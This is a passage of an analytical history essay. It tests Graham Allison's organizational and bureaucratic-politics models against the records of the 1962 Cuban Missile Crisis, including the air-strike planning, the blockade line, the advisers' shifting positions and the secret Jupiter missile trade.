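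The revised edition also gives the intelligence agencies more credit. Six U-2 flights on 17 October produced about 28,000 feet of film, and photographic interpreters examined all of it in roughly a day. No president could have improvised that capacity in a crisis, but it did depend on an earlier president, Dwight Eisenhower. He approved the U-2 in 1954 on condition that the project stay outside the Defense Department's usual procedures, and a secret team had the aircraft flying over the Soviet Union about twenty months later. Leaders who cannot quickly change an old organization can sometimes build a new one if they have a few years.

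### The air strike that grew

Kennedy told the National Security Council on 22 October that "the idea of a quick strike was very tempting" and that he had given it up only the day before. According to Allison's 1968 account, Kennedy and most of the ExComm had wanted a "surgical" attack on the missiles alone, but the Air Force never studied one in detail during the first week. Its planners adapted an existing plan for war with Cuba, which also targeted airfields, storage depots and the artillery facing the US base at Guantánamo. Because they classed the missiles as mobile, they assumed that only extensive bombing would destroy them.

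On 21 October General Walter Sweeney, the head of the Tactical Air Command, told Kennedy that a surgical strike could be no more than 90 per cent effective. Allison called this claim false. Civilian experts re-examined the question in the second week of the crisis and found that crews would need six days to move and reassemble the missiles. A limited strike then became a real option.

The revised edition makes the planners look much less careless. In August Kennedy had asked for a study of ways to eliminate any nuclear launch sites in Cuba, including by a "pinpoint attack". Sweeney's staff worked on the problem through September, and pilots practised on a model of the concrete shelters that protected aircraft at Cuban airfields. The planners counted the points that bombs would have to hit, estimated from practice runs how often bombs would land close enough, and assigned enough flights to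 give a 90 per cent chance of destroying the targets. A much higher chance would have required a disproportionate number of aircraft.

The 90 per cent figure therefore came from the planners' standard method. If an attack had 20 targets and an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 20 would be 0.9²⁰, or only about 12 per cent. A president who feared that a single surviving missile might be fired at an American city had good reason to hesitate.

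The planned attack also grew, from 194 flights to between 350 and 500 within the week, partly because new photographs revealed new targets. Planners added Cuba's MiG-21 fighters, which could have bombed a poorly defended Florida. They also added dozens of anti-aircraft missile sites, because the Air Force believed strongly in suppressing air defences before sending pilots against anything else. These precautions were sensible for an organization responsible for its pilots and likely to be blamed for a raid on Miami, but they would also have made the strike bloodier and more likely to provoke the Soviet Union.

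The planners' standards made the air strike less attractive, and Kennedy chose the blockade, so a routine may have helped to prevent a war without anyone intending it to. But Allison and Zelikow report that Kennedy had other objections to the strike, above all the danger of Soviet retaliation against Berlin, and he might have rejected a smaller strike too. By 25 October, with low-level photographs available, McNamara thought "very few aircraft" would have a fair chance of destroying the missiles, and Kennedy still did not order an attack.

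### Where the Navy drew the line

Allison's strongest example of an organization resisting a president was the blockade line. On 23 October the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, suggested stopping Soviet ships closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time to think. Kennedy's aides wrote in their memoirs that he agreed and overruled the Navy's protests. Allison doubted this. The first ship the Navy boarded was the *Marucla*, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter. From the reported place and time of the boarding, Allison calculated that the destroyer *Pierce*, which took part, must have come from an arc 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba. He believed this was the Navy's original line and concluded that the Navy had never moved it.

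He also noticed that a Soviet tanker, the *Vinnitsa*, reached Havana on 26 October. It could not have been the tanker that the Navy publicly reported hailing the day before, so he inferred that Kennedy had to let one or more ships through while the Navy kept to its own plan.

The Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, which reproduces the Navy's own report, confirms part of his calculation. It lists coordinates for twelve destroyers, all roughly 500 nautical miles from the tip of the island. But Allison and Zelikow say that the line was originally planned for about 800 miles out, and that Kennedy, after talking to Ormsby-Gore, overruled McNamara and had it moved in to 500. If so, Allison located the ships correctly but misinterpreted their position, since they were where Kennedy had told them to be.

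Allison and Zelikow say the 800-mile line was attractive because it kept American ships beyond the range of Soviet IL-28 bombers in Cuba, whereas the 500-mile line was within range. The Navy's report puts the 500-mile line out of range. Because these accounts conflict, some doubt remains about how planners chose the distances, but there is much less doubt that the evidence for naval disobedience has been discredited.

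The Navy's report also offers a less dramatic explanation for ships getting through. The force had nearly a million square miles of sea to watch. It lost track of the *Bucharest*, the tanker it hailed on 25 October, and found her again only when she was already inside the line. At 11 that morning Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, ordered the Navy to board a ship from outside the Soviet bloc that day, and commanders pulled destroyers off their stations to find one. The *Pierce* spent hours shadowing an East German cruise ship that her crew had at first taken for the freighter *Marucla*. Someone had misread the *Marucla*'s name as *Zaruwi*, and she was falsely reported to have turned back. The Navy carried out Gilpatric's order several hours late, boarding the *Marucla* at 7.50 the next morning, about 370 nautical miles from the tip of Cuba and far from the *Pierce*'s assigned station.

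Civilian leaders also controlled which ships the Navy stopped. The Navy had planned to intercept the *Kimovsk*, which carried missiles, but on 24 October the White House told it only to watch the ship, because Soviet ships were turning back. The next day Kennedy ordered that the first vessel boarded should not belong to the Soviet bloc.

### The quarrel between McNamara and Anderson

Allison ended his account of Model II with a scene in the Navy's command centre on 24 October. McNamara asked Admiral Anderson, the head of the Navy, what he would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo. Anderson waved the Navy's manual in his face and said the answer was in there. McNamara replied that he did not care what John Paul Jones, the naval hero of the American Revolution, would have done. Anderson closed the conversation by suggesting that McNamara return to his office and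 let the Navy run the blockade.

Allison and Zelikow still think that there were bitter confrontations, although they note that accounts differ in the details. They report that on the evening of 24 October Anderson told Gilpatric, "From now on, I don't intend to interfere" with the admirals at sea. The Navy's report places nearly the same sentence in a memorandum that Anderson wrote to McNamara on 23 October, where it follows a plan for the first interceptions and a warning about submarines, and ends with an exception for new intelligence. There it reads more like a senior officer leaving tactics to his subordinates than like defiance of a civilian, though Anderson may have repeated it more sharply the next day. The Navy's account of McNamara's visit that evening mentions only a briefing on ship movements and his request to be called if the Navy made contact with a Soviet ship, but the Navy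 had little reason to record an argument in its own history.

The story also suggests too neat a division between cautious civilians and inflexible sailors. That same morning Kennedy had asked to delay any attack on a Soviet submarine, because he did not want the Navy's first attack to be on one. McNamara objected that restricting the commander on the spot would be "extremely dangerous" and could lead to the loss of an American ship, and Kennedy gave way. Later, when McNamara asked Anderson why two destroyers were so far from the line, he learned that they were keeping a Soviet submarine submerged. Allison's worry about limited control has more support here, because the Navy was hunting submarines in its usual way while the White House followed merchant ships by name.

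### Simple rules and complicated behaviour

Bendor and Hammond argue that Model II would have a gap in its logic even if every episode had happened as Allison first told it. Allison reasoned that because people in organizations follow simple rules, organizations behave in simple, predictable ways, but that conclusion does not follow from the premise.

Even a simple rule can produce behavior that is hard to predict, because the behavior also depends on what the rule responds to. In the strategy called tit for tat, a player cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the other player's previous move. The rule is easy to learn, but it can lead to years of peace or to many reprisals, depending on the opponent. A navy that fires only if fired upon would be similarly hard to predict without knowing what the other side will do.

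A rule can also produce irregular behaviour with no outside disturbance at all. Suppose that an agency sets some quantity *x* each year by applying a fixed formula to last year's value:

next *x* = 3.7*x*(1 − *x*)

Starting from 0.4, the values run 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913 and so on, without settling down. They might look random, although each year's value depends only on the previous year's. In such an agency, one year's behaviour would completely determine the next year's without resembling it. Behaviour that is explained by the past could therefore still change a lot from year to year, contrary to what Allison assumed.

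Rules can also combine in many ways. Allison liked to compare foreign policy to chess, but even chess, with only six kinds of piece, allows more games than anyone could ever play. Large organizations have so many rules that several may apply to the same situation and support different actions, so an analyst who knows every rule may still be unable to predict which one an officer will follow.

Bendor and Hammond's other main objection is that organizations can be more capable than the people in them. They can divide a problem among specialists who work at the same time, or give several teams the same task. If each of *n* independent teams has a probability *p* of developing a part by a deadline, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With three teams that each have a 50 per cent chance, that probability is 87.5 per cent. The Navy used this approach for an important component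 of its Polaris missile. Allison drew many of Model II's ideas from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon, who valued routines because they free limited human minds to think about new problems. But Allison started from the perfectly rational decision-maker of Model I, and almost any organization looks clumsy compared with that ideal. Bendor and Hammond ask how well the United States could have found the missiles or run a blockade if it had had to invent every procedure on the spot.

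These arguments are theoretical, and Bendor and Hammond do not claim that any agency in 1962 followed the rules in their examples. The arguments show that Allison needed evidence about how particular organizations behaved and could not deduce that they were rigid from the fact that they had routines. Allison partly anticipated this point, since he called his propositions tendencies that hold "more or less". The reconnaissance and blockade episodes suggest that he was sometimes too quick to assume rigidity when the records were thin.

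### The 1999 revision

By the late 1990s the model had attracted other critics. Hoyt (2000) lists several high-profile critiques, including Bendor and Hammond's article and a 1992 article by David Welch. Allison rewrote most of the book with Zelikow, a historian who had helped to transcribe Kennedy's secret recordings. They used the recordings and new Soviet evidence, and acknowledged that some of the original explanations were wrong and others insufficient.

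They renamed Model II the organizational behaviour model and gave more weight to what routines make possible. They also drew on newer research into organizational culture, according to which people often ask what someone in their position is supposed to do rather than which action would have the best results. This helps to explain why some procedures survive after they stop being efficient. The revised model also allows leaders more influence. They can choose which organization acts, use an old routine in a new setting or start several routines at once.

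Allison and Zelikow keep the inference rule and usefully add that when members of an organization behave as their routines prescribe, their behaviour provides "zero evidence" about what the country's leaders intend in that case. American analysts who searched for a hidden purpose in the exposed Soviet missile sites may have been seeing only the result of crews following a construction manual. "Zero" is probably too strong, because leaders can decide to let a routine run, but the warning matters in any crisis where each side is trying to read the other's intentions.

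The Stanford historian Barton Bernstein argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2000) that the new edition did not explain the crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unsolved. The revised Model II does have one obvious conceptual problem. In this model, organizations mostly continue as before, but leaders sometimes redirect them and failures sometimes transform them. Without a way to predict which of these will happen, the model can fit almost any outcome.

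### What survives, and what would refute it

A narrower version of Model II has held up well. Organizations largely determined when Kennedy learned of the missiles and what kind of air strike he could order. But the claim that leaders can disturb organizations but not control them is too broad, because leaders can control a few activities if they give them enough attention. Kennedy and his advisers controlled the handling of merchant ships because there were few ships, new communications let the White House follow them closely, and senior officials spent hours discussing individual vessels. They could not have given the same attention to every submarine contact or to thousands of nuclear weapons on alert.

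A fair test of the model would start with the plans and manuals in force before a crisis. Researchers would work out what each organization would do if it followed them, then examine the cases in which leaders ordered something different. If leaders usually got what they asked for, in detail and on time, Allison's claim about control would be false. In 1962 the blockade line and the choice of ships count against the claim, and the first week of air-strike planning counts partly in its favour. A few cases from one crisis cannot settle the question, particularly since historians have studied the disputes more closely than the orders that were carried out smoothly.

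Refuting the claim that existing repertoires limit what leaders can do would require different evidence, showing that organizations regularly carried out complex operations they had never rehearsed. The nearest example from the blockade is the signal for telling a submerged Soviet submarine to surface. McNamara asked the Navy for a way to do this on 23 October, and within a day Washington had sent Moscow a description of a new signal. But the signal consisted of practice depth charges, which the Navy already had. The admiral who proposed them chose them partly because nobody knew whether American underwater telephones would work with Soviet equipment.

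## The view that policy comes out of bargaining among officials

Military organizations prepared the air strike and the blockade, but Kennedy's advisers spent most of a week arguing about which to use. Model III, Allison's bureaucratic-politics model, explains a government's act as the result of bargaining among officials with different interests and power. Stephen Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) traces the approach to Richard Neustadt's *Presidential Power* (1960), which Kennedy read with interest and recommended to his associates.

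### Players, stakes and channels

Hoyt quotes Allison and Zelikow's definition of politics as "bargaining along regularized circuits among players positioned hierarchically within the government". The players are the officials who take part in the decision because of their jobs or because the president trusts them. A player's position brings duties and often an organization to look after. The stakes are what each player could gain or lose, which may include the country's security, an agency's budget, the next election or a personal reputation. Power comes from formal authority, control of information and skill in argument, and from what the other players believe about these. The regularized circuits, which Allison called action channels, are the usual routes for a given kind of decision, and they determine who takes part and at what stage.

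Bargaining may produce a policy that no official intended. If one official wants an air strike, another wants negotiations, and each prefers a blockade with a deadline to the other's option, they may settle on the blockade even though neither proposed it.

A maxim sometimes called Miles's law holds that where officials stand depends on where they sit, meaning that their views follow from their jobs. Allison thought an official's position allowed "reliable predictions" of that official's view, but he also wrote that people bring their own "baggage" to a job.

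### From a strike to a blockade

On the morning of 16 October, according to the transcript published by JFK Library (1996), Kennedy said of an attack on the missile sites, "We're certainly going to do number one." Most of his advisers also wanted some kind of strike at first, but several later changed their minds.

| Adviser | 16 October | 17–19 October | 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Broad surprise strike, no invasion | Strike | Strike |
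| McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser | Strike on the missiles alone | No action, then a surprise strike | Strike |
| Robert McNamara, defense secretary | Broad strike if any; by evening, suggests a blockade | Military action, then a blockade | Blockade, then negotiation |
| Dean Rusk, secretary of state | Undecided | Leans to a strike, then to a blockade | Blockade to freeze the build-up |
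| Douglas Dillon, Treasury secretary | Quick strike | Strike | Blockade as an ultimatum |
| John McCone, director of the CIA | Absent | Strike, at first only after a warning | Blockade as an ultimatum |
| Robert Kennedy, attorney general | Doubts about bombing, talk of invasion | Blockade as a first step | Blockade, then a strike if necessary |
| Adlai Stevenson, ambassador to the UN | No strike before diplomacy | Blockade with a plan for a settlement | Blockade, then negotiation |

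McNamara proposed the blockade as an alternative to a strike on the evening of 16 October. *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, a transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow, shows how differently officials judged the missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (Taylor and the heads of the armed services) had told McNamara that the missiles substantially changed the strategic balance. His own view was "Not at all." He thought they were "primarily a domestic political problem", because of Kennedy's public warnings in September. The Chiefs said they would rather do nothing than attack only the missiles, and Kennedy told Taylor, "Let's not let the Chiefs knock us out on this one."

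McCone returned to Washington that night. McCone's (1962) *Memorandum for Discussion*, dated 17 October, proposed giving Khrushchev and Castro 24 hours to start removing the missiles and, if they refused, launching a massive strike. The next day analysts reported sites for longer-range missiles, and Rusk said this had substantially changed his thinking. By McCone's account, Rusk now felt a quick strike would carry the least risk of Soviet counteraction. McNamara had telephoned early that morning to urge more decisive action, but during the meeting he began to stress the consequences of Soviet retaliation. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, argued strongly for a blockade, and by that night most of the group leaned towards one.

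### Kennedy's meeting with the Joint Chiefs

The Chiefs met at 9.00 on the morning of 19 October to agree on their advice before seeing Kennedy at 9.45. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19* summarize that advice as a surprise attack on a wide range of targets, continued reconnaissance and a complete blockade. LeMay, Anderson and Army chief Earle Wheeler also wanted an invasion, while Taylor wanted only to be ready for one.

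*The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) reproduces the conversation from Kennedy's tape. Kennedy began with the danger to Berlin. LeMay thought weakness in Cuba would invite more pressure on Berlin. He also thought a blockade would give the Soviets time to hide the missiles in the woods and then lead "right into war." "This is almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich," he said. The editors note that the missiles were far too large to move into dense woods, which American officials did not realize for several more days.

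Anderson said the Navy could carry out a blockade but advised against it, partly because it would bring an immediate confrontation with Soviet ships. David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, asked how the government would explain attacking the missiles in Cuba when it had lived for months with a greater threat from Soviet territory. He still concluded that removing the missiles would require a large force. When LeMay told Kennedy, "You're in a pretty bad fix," Kennedy replied, "You're in there with me."

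The tape kept running after Kennedy left. Shoup told LeMay that he had "pulled the rug right out from under" Kennedy and complained, with a lot of swearing, about doing things piecemeal. Wheeler thought Kennedy clearly wanted the blockade.

The tape of the meeting suggests that Kennedy was less settled than he appears in History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 4)*, which presents the meeting as his announcement of a decision he had already made. He asked how soon the strike could be ready, and LeMay answered that the Air Force could attack at dawn on 21 October but would prefer 23 October. Naftali and Zelikow think Kennedy came away less sure about the blockade, perhaps because of the Chiefs and perhaps because Bundy had also urged a strike that morning. Bundy later recorded that Kennedy asked him, just before leaving Washington, to keep the air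 strike option open.

### How the two camps came together

Kennedy then flew to Ohio and Illinois to campaign, and his advisers argued at the State Department until 7 p.m. Leonard Meeker, a department lawyer, took the minutes (Teaching American History, *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, 1962). Bundy said that after a sleepless night he favoured a strike, because a blockade would not remove the missiles. Dillon, McCone, Taylor and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson agreed with him. McNamara preferred the blockade, and George Ball, Rusk's deputy, was wavering. Robert Kennedy said with a grin that he too had spoken to the President that morning, and that a sneak attack "was not in our traditions".

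Rusk had the group divide into two teams, one to plan each option. The blockade team finished first, and the whole group spent about two hours on its plan but little more than half an hour on the strike plan. Taylor had argued in the morning that choosing a blockade meant giving up the strike. During the afternoon, however, McNamara and other military representatives began to say that a strike could still follow if the blockade failed. An official who wanted a strike could now accept a blockade as the first step. Robert Kennedy noticed the change, and by the next day Dillon and McCone had moved to supporting a blockade with a 72-hour deadline. This is probably the best evidence for Model III in the American record, although Dillon and McCone may have been persuaded by the argument rather than giving something up in a bargain.

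Kennedy returned on 20 October and heard the competing plans. JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) show him assembling a policy from several of them. He chose the blockade but told the military to be ready to attack the missile sites by 22 or 23 October. He limited the strike plans to the missiles, although Taylor wanted to hit Soviet aircraft as well. Stevenson wanted to offer the Soviets a withdrawal from American bases, but Kennedy refused to open negotiations that way. Kennedy accepted or rejected each part himself, so although the package looks like a compromise, it did not come from officials trading concessions.

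### Whose view followed from his office

The maxim works best for the Joint Chiefs as a group, all of whom recommended military force, and less well for their individual services. Anderson, the Navy's chief, might have been expected to welcome a blockade that gave the Navy the leading part, but he opposed it. Taylor, an Army general, resisted an invasion that would have relied heavily on the Army. He warned against stepping into "that deep mud in Cuba" and did not want American troops tied down there if a crisis came in Berlin.

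Stevenson, the ambassador to the UN, argued for negotiation, as the maxim would predict. Rusk spoke for the allies on 16 October, as one might expect of a secretary of state, but two days later he was leaning towards a strike and thought the alliance would hold together anyway. McCone declined to join the team planning the strike because of his intelligence duties, but those duties did not stop him from supporting a strike.

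McNamara is the clearest exception to the maxim, since he ran the Defense Department and argued against its senior officers. A defender could reply that a defense secretary's job is to keep the services under civilian control, but then the maxim could have explained his position whichever side he took.

The Treasury had no obvious interest in bombing Cuba, yet Dillon supported a strike until 20 October. Acheson held no government office. Bundy kept the same job all week while his preference changed from a limited strike to no action and then to a surprise attack, so his job alone cannot explain his views.

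Robert Kennedy's position is harder to determine. On 16 October he wondered aloud whether the United States should "get into it, and get it over with", and even whether it could stage an incident to justify a war. According to the State Department notes, Taylor told the other Chiefs on 19 October that Kennedy was a member of the team favouring an attack. Meeker's minutes conflict with this and are probably more reliable on this point, because he took notes in the room. The other notes date from 1976 and rest on transcripts that the military has apparently since destroyed. In either record, Kennedy's view had little to do with his job running the Justice Department.

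Scholars doubted the maxim long before most of these records were available. Hoyt summarizes two criticisms that the political scientist Robert Art made in 1973. Art argued that presidents appoint people who share their outlook, so their advisers should seldom disagree much. Kennedy had appointed most of his advisers, yet they disagreed a great deal, so this criticism fits October 1962 poorly. Art's second criticism, which is more damaging, was that Allison accepted that national, organizational, domestic and personal interests all influence an official but gave no way to predict which would matter most.

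Steve Smith reviewed the model in *Allison and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1980) and returned to it in an article of 1984–85. Hoyt lists the later article among rigorous studies that found no tie between officials' roles and their policy positions. The article examined the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980. That case does not obviously contradict the idea that officials' roles shape their positions, because the secretary of state opposed the mission and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs supported it.

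### Krasner's objection

Krasner thought the model was wrong about the president, whom Allison sometimes described as one chief among several. In Krasner's view, the president chooses most of the players, and they know he can dismiss them. He also shapes the action channels, and the most important channel is "the President's ear". Robert Kennedy played a leading part in the crisis because his brother listened to him, though his office gave him no claim to one. A president who pays attention can also demand new options or overrule everyone, as Kennedy did when he narrowed the strike plans.

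Krasner also objected on moral grounds that if the bureaucracy makes policy, voters have no reason to punish a president for it, and leaders have a convenient excuse for their failures. He had Vietnam in mind, which the historian Arthur Schlesinger had called a war that no president "desired or intended". His objection is a good reason to be suspicious when officials blame the system, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

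Krasner's argument about evidence is stronger. Allison listed the pressures that ruled out doing nothing, including the coming election, Kennedy's standing in Congress and a fear of impeachment. Krasner replied that another president might have accepted those consequences, so the office alone did not force Kennedy to act. The tapes give Krasner some support, because part of the pressure on Kennedy came from a promise he had chosen to make in his public warnings. He regretted those warnings on 16 October, saying, "Last month I should have said that we don't care."

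Krasner accepted that agencies can set policy when a president is not paying attention, but he held the president responsible for that too, because presidents decide what to attend to. That judgment seems too harsh, since no president can follow everything a government does. Krasner found Allison more convincing on how the government carried out the blockade than on how Kennedy chose it, although his main example was the doubtful story of the blockade line.

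### Whether the crisis was a fair test

Model III is least likely to hold in a crisis that the president follows closely, because other officials then have the least freedom. If bargaining had clearly decided the outcome in October 1962, that would have been strong evidence for the model. Its failure to explain the crisis would be much weaker evidence against using it to explain ordinary decisions on budgets or weapons, to which a president may give only a few minutes.

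Hoyt defends the model by arguing that it applies only when a group makes the decision, no single member can settle the matter, and the central members disagree. Kennedy's advisers disagreed, but he could settle the matter alone. Hoyt therefore considers the missile crisis a poor choice of case and recommends cases that meet all three conditions.

Hoyt overstates how separate Kennedy was from the group. He writes that Kennedy did not attend an ExComm meeting on 18 October until the evening, when he announced his decision for the blockade. But McCone's record places Kennedy at the meeting that began at eleven that morning, and the decision was open again the next day. Kennedy had the final say, but he heard his advisers' arguments while he was still deciding.

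### Whether a different cabinet would have attacked

Taken strictly, the maxim is a kind of structural determinism. If an official's view depended only on his office, any other defense secretary would have argued as McNamara did, and changing the cabinet would have changed nothing. Because the maxim has many exceptions, it is plausible that different advisers would have given Kennedy different advice.

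On the morning of 19 October, five of the advisers in Meeker's minutes spoke for a strike, while McNamara and Robert Kennedy opposed one. If McNamara had agreed with the Chiefs, the blockade would have lost its earliest advocate, and the claim that a strike could follow a blockade would have been less persuasive. Three days earlier, President Kennedy had expected to bomb the missiles. If his advisers had been more united behind a strike, he might well have been more likely to order one.

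It is hard to say how much Kennedy's choice of advisers affected the outcome. Thompson was also arguing for a blockade, so the option did not depend on McNamara alone. A president inclined to attack might also have appointed more advisers who favoured attacking, so the cabinet's effect is difficult to separate from the president's. The most useful comparison would keep Kennedy and change only his advisers. To estimate the result, we would need to know how far his actual advisers persuaded him and how far he was looking for support for a view he already held.

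## The view that leaders' choices decided the outcome

People who credit Kennedy with the peaceful outcome usually start with the fact that he expected on 16 October to bomb the missile sites but never gave the order. *And after we've struck Cuba*, in the London Review of Books, suggests that the greatest danger probably came in the first two or three days, before anyone outside the government knew about the missiles. Kennedy used the secrecy to gain time. He kept to his public schedule, and a caption in Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969) records that he received the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 18 October without revealing what he knew. He then chose the blockade over an attack, declined to retaliate for the U-2 lost on 27 October, and secretly offered to give up the Jupiter missiles in Turkey.

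Kennedy's fear for Berlin explains some of his caution. He told the Joint Chiefs on 19 October that a Soviet seizure of the city in response to an attack on Cuba "leaves me only one alternative, which is to fire nuclear weapons". In Naftali and Zelikow's transcript, LeMay answers that Moscow would not retaliate if Washington made clear it would fight for Berlin. Taylor expected some reprisal, but a smaller one. All three men had the same intelligence about Soviet forces, but Kennedy, who had the power to order an attack, thought it more dangerous than the other two did.

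### The Jupiter trade

The United States had begun placing Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey in 1961. They stood above ground, could not be moved and took a long time to prepare for launch. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that they were useless for retaliation and therefore looked like weapons for a first strike. On 16 October Kennedy wondered aloud why Khrushchev would put missiles in Cuba, comparing it to the United States suddenly putting some in Turkey. Bundy replied, "Well we did it, Mr. President."

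Kennedy was open to an exchange early on, but on 22 October he told Rusk that he would negotiate about the Jupiters only after the Soviets had agreed to withdraw their own missiles. The next day two journalists acting for Robert Kennedy separately mentioned a trade to Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer in Washington. The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) concludes that the President had apparently not authorized this, and that the hint, together with a newspaper column by Walter Lippmann, probably encouraged Khrushchev to publicly demand the Jupiters' removal on 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis.

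Most of the ExComm wanted to answer Khrushchev's first letter and avoid the subject of Turkey. Kennedy resisted, saying that to any rational man the Soviet proposal would "look like a very fair trade". He was unusually willing to make the concession, but his advisers worked out how he could make it. Raymond Hare, the American ambassador to Turkey, suggested a way round the problem in a cable, and Rusk proposed telling the Soviets privately that the Jupiters would be leaving anyway. Bundy's memoir, reprinted by the National Security Archive beside other participants' accounts, describes nine men meeting in Kennedy's office that evening and quickly agreeing to Rusk's proposal. The journalist Fred Kaplan therefore oversimplifies when he says, in WNYC Studios' *Missile Crisis Memories*, that everybody else in the room wanted to bomb the missiles and only Kennedy wanted the trade.

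Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin at the Justice Department at a quarter to eight. According to *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962), Kennedy said that the military was pressing the President to return fire over Cuba. He warned that if the United States bombed the missile bases, the Soviet government would respond somewhere in Europe and a real war would begin. He asked for an answer the next day and called this a request, not an ultimatum. When Dobrynin asked about the missiles in Turkey, Kennedy replied that the President saw no insurmountable difficulty. He said that withdrawing them would take four or five months because NATO had formally approved them, and that the President could say nothing about it in public.

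Robert Kennedy's *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962) gives a tougher version. Kennedy writes that he told Dobrynin that if the Soviets did not remove the bases, "we would remove them", and that there could be "no quid pro quo" over Turkey. In the next sentence, which someone crossed out by hand, he recalls telling Dobrynin that he was sure the matter could be resolved satisfactorily after four or five months.

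On Turkey, Dobrynin's cable is better evidence than Robert Kennedy's memorandum. Dobrynin wrote it that night for a government that needed to know exactly what the Americans had offered. The memorandum is dated 30 October, the day Robert Kennedy handed back a letter in which Khrushchev had put the bargain in writing. In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Robert Kennedy confirms the "understanding" but refuses to exchange letters about it, because such a document "could cause irreparable harm to my political career". He argues that an oral promise is enough, since his brother had kept an earlier one to withdraw American troops from Thailand.

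It seems fair to call this a trade, because Robert Kennedy offered it on the condition that Khrushchev accept the other terms, and he confirmed it after Khrushchev had done so. The American Interest argues that it was not quite a trade, and Bernstein called it a hedged promise. President Kennedy's aides denied the deal for decades. At a conference in Moscow in January 1989, his former speechwriter Theodore Sorensen admitted that he had edited *Thirteen Days* and removed a "very explicit" reference to the deal from Robert Kennedy's diary.

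It is less clear that the trade ended the crisis. According to The American Interest, Khrushchev had already told his colleagues in the Presidium, the ruling Soviet committee, that he would give in before Dobrynin's cable arrived. The warning in the cable then made them act faster. If that is right, the offer shows how far Kennedy was prepared to go but does little to explain why Khrushchev withdrew.

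### The plan to go through the United Nations

Kennedy may have been prepared to go further. In a letter that organizers read aloud at a conference in March 1987, Rusk revealed that Kennedy had arranged a fallback in case Khrushchev insisted on an open exchange. Rusk was to telephone Andrew Cordier, a former UN official, and dictate a statement for the UN secretary-general, U Thant, proposing that both sides remove their missiles. Kennedy could then accept a UN proposal rather than a Soviet demand. Cordier was to pass the statement on only after a further signal, which never came.

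The Los Angeles Times article *Would Have Made '62 Swap With Khrushchev, Rusk Says* reports that the letter astonished the former Kennedy advisers at the conference. Rusk said only he, Kennedy and Cordier had known of the plan, and the other two were dead by then. The account therefore depends on Rusk's memory after 25 years. Rusk also said Kennedy would not necessarily have used the plan straight away and was considering a tighter blockade.

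In a recording from 29 October, however, Kennedy told the heads of the Navy and the Marine Corps that "we had decided Saturday night" to begin an air strike on Tuesday, 30 October. The recording does not depend on later recollection, but Kennedy was talking to officers who had urged him to attack, and he had reason to sound resolute. The National Security Archive's *Tommy Thompson, Kremlinologist* (2018) describes him as having two options left on 27 October, a strike the following Tuesday or a trade. He could have prepared for both without having chosen between them. Bernstein found that the declassified records he studied did not show what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had held out, and neither Rusk's letter nor the remark of 29 October settles the question.

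### What Kennedy took from *The Guns of August*

Many accounts trace Kennedy's caution to Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a popular history of the first month of the First World War. It came out in February 1962, and McNamara gave Kennedy a copy. According to *The Dramatist* (*Humanities*, 2012), Tuchman described how the "pull of military schedules" dragged governments into war while their leaders tried to draw back. General staffs demanded the order to move before their opponents gained an hour's start. Yet she did not think such outcomes inevitable, and she told the story through the ambitions and prejudices of particular men. A president could find in the book both the danger that Allison later described in Model II and some hope of resisting it.

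Tuchman's book covers little of how the war began. She deliberately left out Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia and Russia, and covered the weeks between the archduke's assassination and 1 August in one paragraph. Most of the last two-thirds of the book is about mobilization and fighting.

The best evidence of Kennedy's interest in how wars begin predates the crisis. History News Network's *The Book That Stopped an Outbreak of Nuclear War* quotes a July 1962 letter to Khrushchev in which Kennedy wrote that "the failure of communication, misunderstanding and mutual irritation" had often contributed to past decisions to fight. The quoted passage does not mention Tuchman or 1914. Kennedy also did not consistently blame misunderstanding. Real Time 1960s' *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev* reports that on 23 July he told journalists that the problem with Moscow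 was "a difference of viewpoint", not communications.

Kennedy's *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 22, 1962* is similarly ambiguous. He wrote that his greatest concern had been that Moscow might not "correctly understand the will and determination of the United States". This could reflect the lesson of 1914, to fear miscalculation, or the lesson of the 1930s, that aggressors advance when they doubt their opponents' will.

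On the tapes, Rusk refers to Tuchman's *The Guns of August*. *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis* records him on 18 October reminding the group of "the guns of August", when events produced a situation that none of the governments had really wanted. He was arguing for consulting Khrushchev before attacking. The index to Naftali and Zelikow's volume of recordings up to 21 October lists Tuchman only once, for the footnote explaining Rusk's remark, so Kennedy may or may not have mentioned her in the second week. History News Network's *Popular Histories Have Influenced World Leaders, Sometimes For the Better* says that Kennedy referred to the book often during the crisis, but gives no source.

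Kennedy's most famous comment on the book comes from his brother's recollection. On the evening of 26 October, he is supposed to have told Robert Kennedy, Sorensen and his aide Kenneth O'Donnell that he would not let anyone write a comparable book called *The Missiles of October*. The recollection is weaker evidence than the letters or the tapes, because Robert Kennedy was planning a political career when he wrote it and Sorensen altered the text before publication. After reading a draft, O'Donnell reportedly told Robert Kennedy, "I thought your brother was president during the missile crisis." Robert Kennedy replied, "He's not running, and I am," in the version that History News Network prints.

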